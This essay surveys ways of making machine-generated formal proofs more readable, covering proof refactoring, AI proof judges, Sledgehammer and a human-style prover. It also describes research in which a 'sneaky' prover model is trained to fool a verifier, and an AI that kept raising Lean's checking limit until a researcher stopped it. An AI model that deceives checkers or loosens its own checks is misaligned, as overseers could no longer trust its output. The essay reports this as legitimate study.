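Tao's challenge about laws 650 and 448 could provide material for an experiment. One group of mathematicians could read Vampire's 62-step proof, and a second could read Krympa's 20-step proof. A third could read the 20-step proof with a one-sentence note that law 650 forces x∗y = x. All three groups could then answer questions like those Fuller and colleagues asked. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the shorter proof was easier to understand, and comparing the last two would show how much the note helps.

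## What could a search minimise instead of length?

A search that minimises length returns a short proof whether or not it helps a reader. For example, we can prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n by factoring it as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Three consecutive numbers always include an even number and a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by 6. We could instead have a tactic check the six possible remainders of n on division by 6. In Lean this can take less text, because one call to the tactic covers every case. But the factoring also helps a reader show that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24, which the check does not.

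A proof can also get shorter by losing labels that help the reader follow it. The factoring proof might state "one of these numbers is a multiple of 3" as a named claim and use it only once. Removing the name would save a few tokens, but the reader would no longer see where one stage ends and the next begins.

Penalising slow checking, as the developers of ProofOptimizer did, discourages brute force, but a proof that a computer checks quickly can still be cryptic.

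### Cost to a particular reader

A search could instead minimise the number of steps that a given reader has to work through. Suppose proof A has 5 steps and cites a lemma whose proof takes 40 steps, while proof B reaches the same theorem in 12 elementary steps. With A, a reader who knows the lemma works through 5 steps, and one who has to learn it works through 45. With B, both work through 12, so the better proof depends on the reader.

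If the program doesn't know who will read the proof, it could minimise the average number of steps across readers. When a share p of readers know the lemma, A takes 5 + 40(1 − p) steps on average, which is below 12 only if p is more than 82.5 per cent.

The lemma may also be useful in other proofs. Suppose it takes 40 steps to learn, and several theorems each have a 5-step proof that uses it and a 12-step proof that doesn't. For five theorems, learning the lemma and reading the short proofs takes 65 steps, while reading the 12-step proofs takes 60. For six theorems, the totals are 70 and 72, so learning the lemma takes fewer steps overall.

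These sums treat all steps as equally hard. They also assume that a reader who doesn't know a lemma will study its proof, though many would take the lemma on trust. But counting tokens is less realistic, because it assumes the reader already knows every theorem in mathlib.

If a prover can draw on a large library, the shortest proof may be ridiculous. In *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2016) point out that a prover with every result of real analysis available might prove that the sine function is continuous by citing the facts that sine is differentiable and that differentiable functions are continuous. They call this "clearly an absurd proof" because it uses more advanced results to establish a simpler one.

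They therefore chose a separate library for each problem. The library represented what a reader would already know, and a person had to decide what to put in it. In a proof about continuous functions and closed sets, their program had to prove along the way that continuous functions preserve limits. After they added that fact to the library, the program found a shorter proof that they liked better. If that fact had been the theorem to prove, adding it would have made the proof trivial.

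### Reorganising a proof

*Proof-Refactor*, a system from June 2026, has no length target. It revises a finished Lean proof in four phases:

1. **Extraction.** A language model picks out parts of the proof that are worth separating, and a special tactic turns each part into a temporary theorem.
2. **Helper design.** The system groups similar parts and designs lemmas for them, which should be more general than the parts themselves.
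3. **Proving.** It proves the temporary theorems and the new lemmas, usually with the original code as a guide.
4. **Repair.** It rewrites the original proof to use the new lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits the Lean code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro advises mainly on which parts to extract and which lemmas to write. Each phase starts afresh from the Lean file the previous phase produced.

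One example is a 1968 Putnam problem, which is to show that for any list K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rational numbers is not contained in any set on the list. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

A compact set of rationals can't contain every rational in an interval, because some sequence of those rationals converges to an irrational number. So for each n we can choose a rational qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of 0 and not in Kₙ. These numbers converge to 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set S. No Kₙ contains S, because Kₙ doesn't contain qₙ.

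The original Lean proof has 86 lines, many of which show from first principles that S is compact. A rival system moved that part almost unchanged into a lemma about this particular kind of set, which left 84 lines. *Proof-Refactor* wrote two general lemmas instead. One states that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The other states that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. Mathlib already has a theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact, so the new version needs 52 lines. Its main proof follows the argument in the previous paragraph fairly closely.

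Some of the system's lemmas are less reusable. It wrote four for a 1971 problem about polynomials, and three of them concern sequences in which each term is 1 more than the square of the previous term. Few other proofs will need these three lemmas, though they still mark stages in the argument.

The developers compared the two systems on 12 AI-written proofs from the 2025 Putnam and 96 from PutnamBench. A language model scored each revised proof from 1 to 5 on fifteen criteria, which the developers grouped into five categories.

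| | Putnam 2025, rival | Putnam 2025, *Proof-Refactor* | PutnamBench, rival | PutnamBench, *Proof-Refactor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.01 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Statements of lemmas | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Use of tactics | 4.04 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Reuse | 4.00 | 4.29 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Human readability | 3.99 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Average | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
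| Words removed | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

On the 2025 problems, the system with the better scores removed fewer words. The scoring instructions are meant to prevent gaming: the judge is told not to reward a proof for being short or having many lemmas, and to penalise unused lemmas, lemmas that merely rename another result, and powerful tactics that hide the main idea. But *Proof-Refactor* never searched for proofs that would raise its score, so this evaluation doesn't show how well the instructions would prevent gaming by a program that did.

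People also reviewed 28 of the problems using the same instructions, and on 21 they chose the same system as the language model did. That is clearly better than chance, but it shows only that people and the model apply the instructions similarly. Nobody tested whether readers understood the revised proofs better.

In a follow-up experiment on some of the problems, *Proof-Refactor* won on 39.1 per cent and lost on 52.2 per cent, even though its average gain was positive. Its gains must therefore have been larger on average than its losses. The developers describe this as a comparison with the original proofs, but the gains they list are identical to those over the rival system, so it is unclear which comparison the percentages refer to. Without Gemini's advice, the average gain of 0.31 became a loss of 0.55.

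### A line count and an expert

In Ilin and Nugent's algebraic geometry project, the AI's first complete version had about 5,000 lines of code. After the expert review, the AI worked through a list of the complaints, then tried to cut lines while keeping the code correct. This removed redundancy, but Ilin and Nugent concluded that short code was only a proxy for a good library.

Their examples show that a line count can miss the harm done by unnecessary definitions. One of the AI's definitions, familyMap, is another name for mathlib's Sigma.desc and saves a single character each time someone types it. Another named the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space, which mathlib can already express with a "less than" sign. Such definitions add very few lines, but a reader has to look each one up. They can also stop some tactics from working, because those tactics depend on the form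 of a statement to select the next step.

The AI did well on requests with a clear end point, such as renaming a file. It did worse when the reviewer asked for a usable set of basic facts about cohomology, a central tool in the proof. Whenever a later proof needed a fact, the AI added another lemma, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. This made later proofs much cleaner, but a person would have looked for a few general facts that future users could build on, including some that this project didn't need.

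A limit on checking work had a more useful effect. Early in the project, the AI kept raising the limit on how much work Lean would do to check a proof, at one point to 12.8 million heartbeats. One of the researchers told it to make everything compile within Lean's default limit. Removing the higher limits increased the number of unfinished steps from 3 to 24, and the AI recovered partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas. Unlike a limit on text, this limit covers the work done inside a tactic. But it doesn't ensure that the pieces make sense, and some of the more technical proofs were still hard to read at the end.

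Since one of the two researchers judged both versions, the result is one person's assessment of one project.

### Can a language model replace the reviewer?

The expert's first review took a week, which is far too slow for a search that tries thousands of proofs. ProofJudge, which Caldwell released in August 2026, uses a language model to review proofs instead. The model scores each proof from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria: use of the library, choice of automation, clear structure, quality of the theorem's statement, and adherence to mathlib's conventions. It can search the library before scoring, for instance to check whether a proof repeats an existing result.

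Caldwell tested this on the 218 mathlib declarations, using the first version of each and the version reviewers accepted. Six models scored each version separately, with no indication that another existed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score for 80.8 per cent of the declarations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest model, did so for 63.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Sonnet 5 had helped to select the declarations by finding ones that changed significantly during review, which may have favoured it.

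The scores are unstable. Rerunning a model on the same declarations reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Such errors matter more in a search than in a single review. If a program writes 64 equally good versions of a proof and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps the one the judge overrated most. Averaging several runs would reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias. Caldwell suggests eventually using the scores as a reward for training provers and lists making the judge less noisy as future work.

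Even a perfect version of this judge would predict only what mathlib's reviewers accept. They care about reuse, consistent naming and readability, and the first two may not help a student reading one proof.

Petrov and colleagues tried to separate ease of reading from length. A language model compared pairs of prose solutions to the same problem and chose which was easier to follow and, separately, which needed less calculation. GPT-5.4 wrote the solutions that the language model judged easiest to follow, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise ones.

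The models differed greatly in concision but little in how easy their solutions were to follow. By the ratings that Petrov and colleagues calculated, the most concise model would beat the least concise in about 99 per cent of comparisons, but the easiest to follow would beat the hardest in only 65 per cent. Asking a model for shorter proofs largely worked, but asking for easier ones apparently did not. With a strong request for brevity, a model's solutions would typically beat its ordinary ones on concision about 94 per cent of the time. With a request for an easier proof, the figure for ease was only about 54 per cent, when 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

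Petrov and colleagues don't treat either end of these scales as better for everyone. A compressed solution may suit an expert who can fill in the gaps, and a solution that uses easier techniques may have less original ideas.

The statistics in *Lean Census*, such as the number of intermediate claims per theorem and how often other results use a lemma, are easy to compute and need no judge. But they describe whole libraries, and a search could easily improve them without making proofs clearer. For example, it could lower the number of intermediate claims by turning each one into a separate lemma that the library uses once. It is not yet known whether these statistics match reviewers' idea of quality. One test would be whether a project's code moves closer to mathlib's figures as reviewers revise it for inclusion.

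AI reviewers already check contributions to Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that launched in July 2026. They use published criteria, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. Tau Ceti has the smallest share of private declarations among the AI-written libraries in *Lean Census*, but its share is still more than three times that of any human-written library there. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reviews from other differences between the libraries. The Lean FRO also lists a competition, the SAIR Mathematics Distillation Challenge, but gives no judgements of readability from it. The organisers announced its two stages in March and April 2026.

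### Rewriting a prover's output

Researchers were trying to make machine-found proofs readable long before language models could judge proofs. Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle, sends a user's goal to outside provers such as E and Vampire. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer usually gives the user a single line that lists the lemmas needed and calls one of Isabelle's own tactics to find the proof again. *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs* (Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, 2015) describes such a line as a structured proof "compressed to the extreme", which can be slow to check and very cryptic.

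An extension of Sledgehammer writes out the intermediate steps. It first turns a proof by contradiction into a direct one. Suppose we know B, and a prover assumes that C is false and deduces that B is false, which is a contradiction. The direct version starts from B and deduces C. Longer proofs may also need to be split into cases.

Sledgehammer then merges two steps if the proof uses the result of one only in the other, and if checking the merged step takes at most 50 per cent longer than checking both separately. In one example this reduced a proof from 54 steps to 29. Blanchette and colleagues based the merging on checking time because they could measure it precisely, unlike intelligibility. Users who find the result too terse can limit how many steps Sledgehammer merges.

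In one of the resulting proofs, every step is a simple equality or inequality. Another includes the odd claim that either n − n is less than the length of a certain list or n is less than n. A third is baffling until the reader works out that the function mm picks an element that belongs to one set but not another. A short comment explaining mm would have helped more than removing steps.

Blanchette and colleagues chose and assessed these examples themselves. Some users told them they had turned on the detailed proofs to understand an argument, but the formal evaluation measured only whether Isabelle could check the results. Isabelle needed the added detail to check 104 of the 7,893 proofs that the outside provers found.

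### A prover that works like a person

Ganesalingam and Gowers's prover takes only the kinds of step that mathematicians take, so it can turn each one into a sentence. They concluded that they couldn't add natural prose to the output of an ordinary prover. They compare that task to recovering a readable program from machine code, which no longer contains the structure that people need.

For example, the program can prove that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if each of its points has some distance within which every point is also in the set. The program takes a point x in both sets and finds a distance η that works for one set and a distance θ that works for the other. It then looks for a distance δ no larger than either and chooses the smaller of the two.

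The program reasons forward from known facts where possible and never backtracks, so it stops if it gets stuck. This keeps its proofs natural but limits it to routine problems, all of which ordinary provers could already solve.

Gowers tested the program's proofs on readers of his blog. For each of five theorems, he posted one proof by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student, and asked for comments and marks for clarity and style. He didn't mention that a program had written any of them, and nobody suspected it. For most of the theorems, readers preferred the proofs by people.

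They complained, among other things, that the program explained how it had arrived at a value such as the smaller of η and θ instead of stating the value at the start. Ganesalingam and Gowers believe that people find a proof explanatory when they can see how someone might have thought of it, which these passages showed. They planned for later versions to write both a concise proof and a longer account of its discovery.

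In a second test, Gowers told readers that a program had written one proof of each theorem and asked them to pick it out. Each theorem received at least 300 votes, and about half were correct, even though the program ended every proof with the telltale phrase "we are done". These tests show that readers found the program's style plausible, but they didn't measure whether anyone understood its proofs.

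### Training against a weaker checker

Another approach is to train a language model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can tell whether it is correct.

Training alternated between two models. The smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger one, the prover, was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, provided they were actually correct when it was in a "helpful" role and wrong when it was in a "sneaky" role. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would have trained on few errors designed to fool it. After each round, the verifier trained on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so the prover had to adapt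 again.

People with limited time then judged whether solutions were correct. As the model's training progressed, their accuracy rose on helpful solutions and fell on sneaky ones. Making solutions clearer to a small model therefore made them clearer to people, but training a model to deceive the small one also made its errors harder for people to catch.

Training for legibility limited the prover's gain in accuracy, a tradeoff that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A prover trained only to get correct answers solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to check. The prover from the two-role game stayed legible and was more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness.

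Lean already checks whether a formal proof is correct, so training a verifier to predict correctness would add nothing. For formal proofs, the smaller model would need a different task, such as stating the proof's main idea or using the proof to prove a related theorem.
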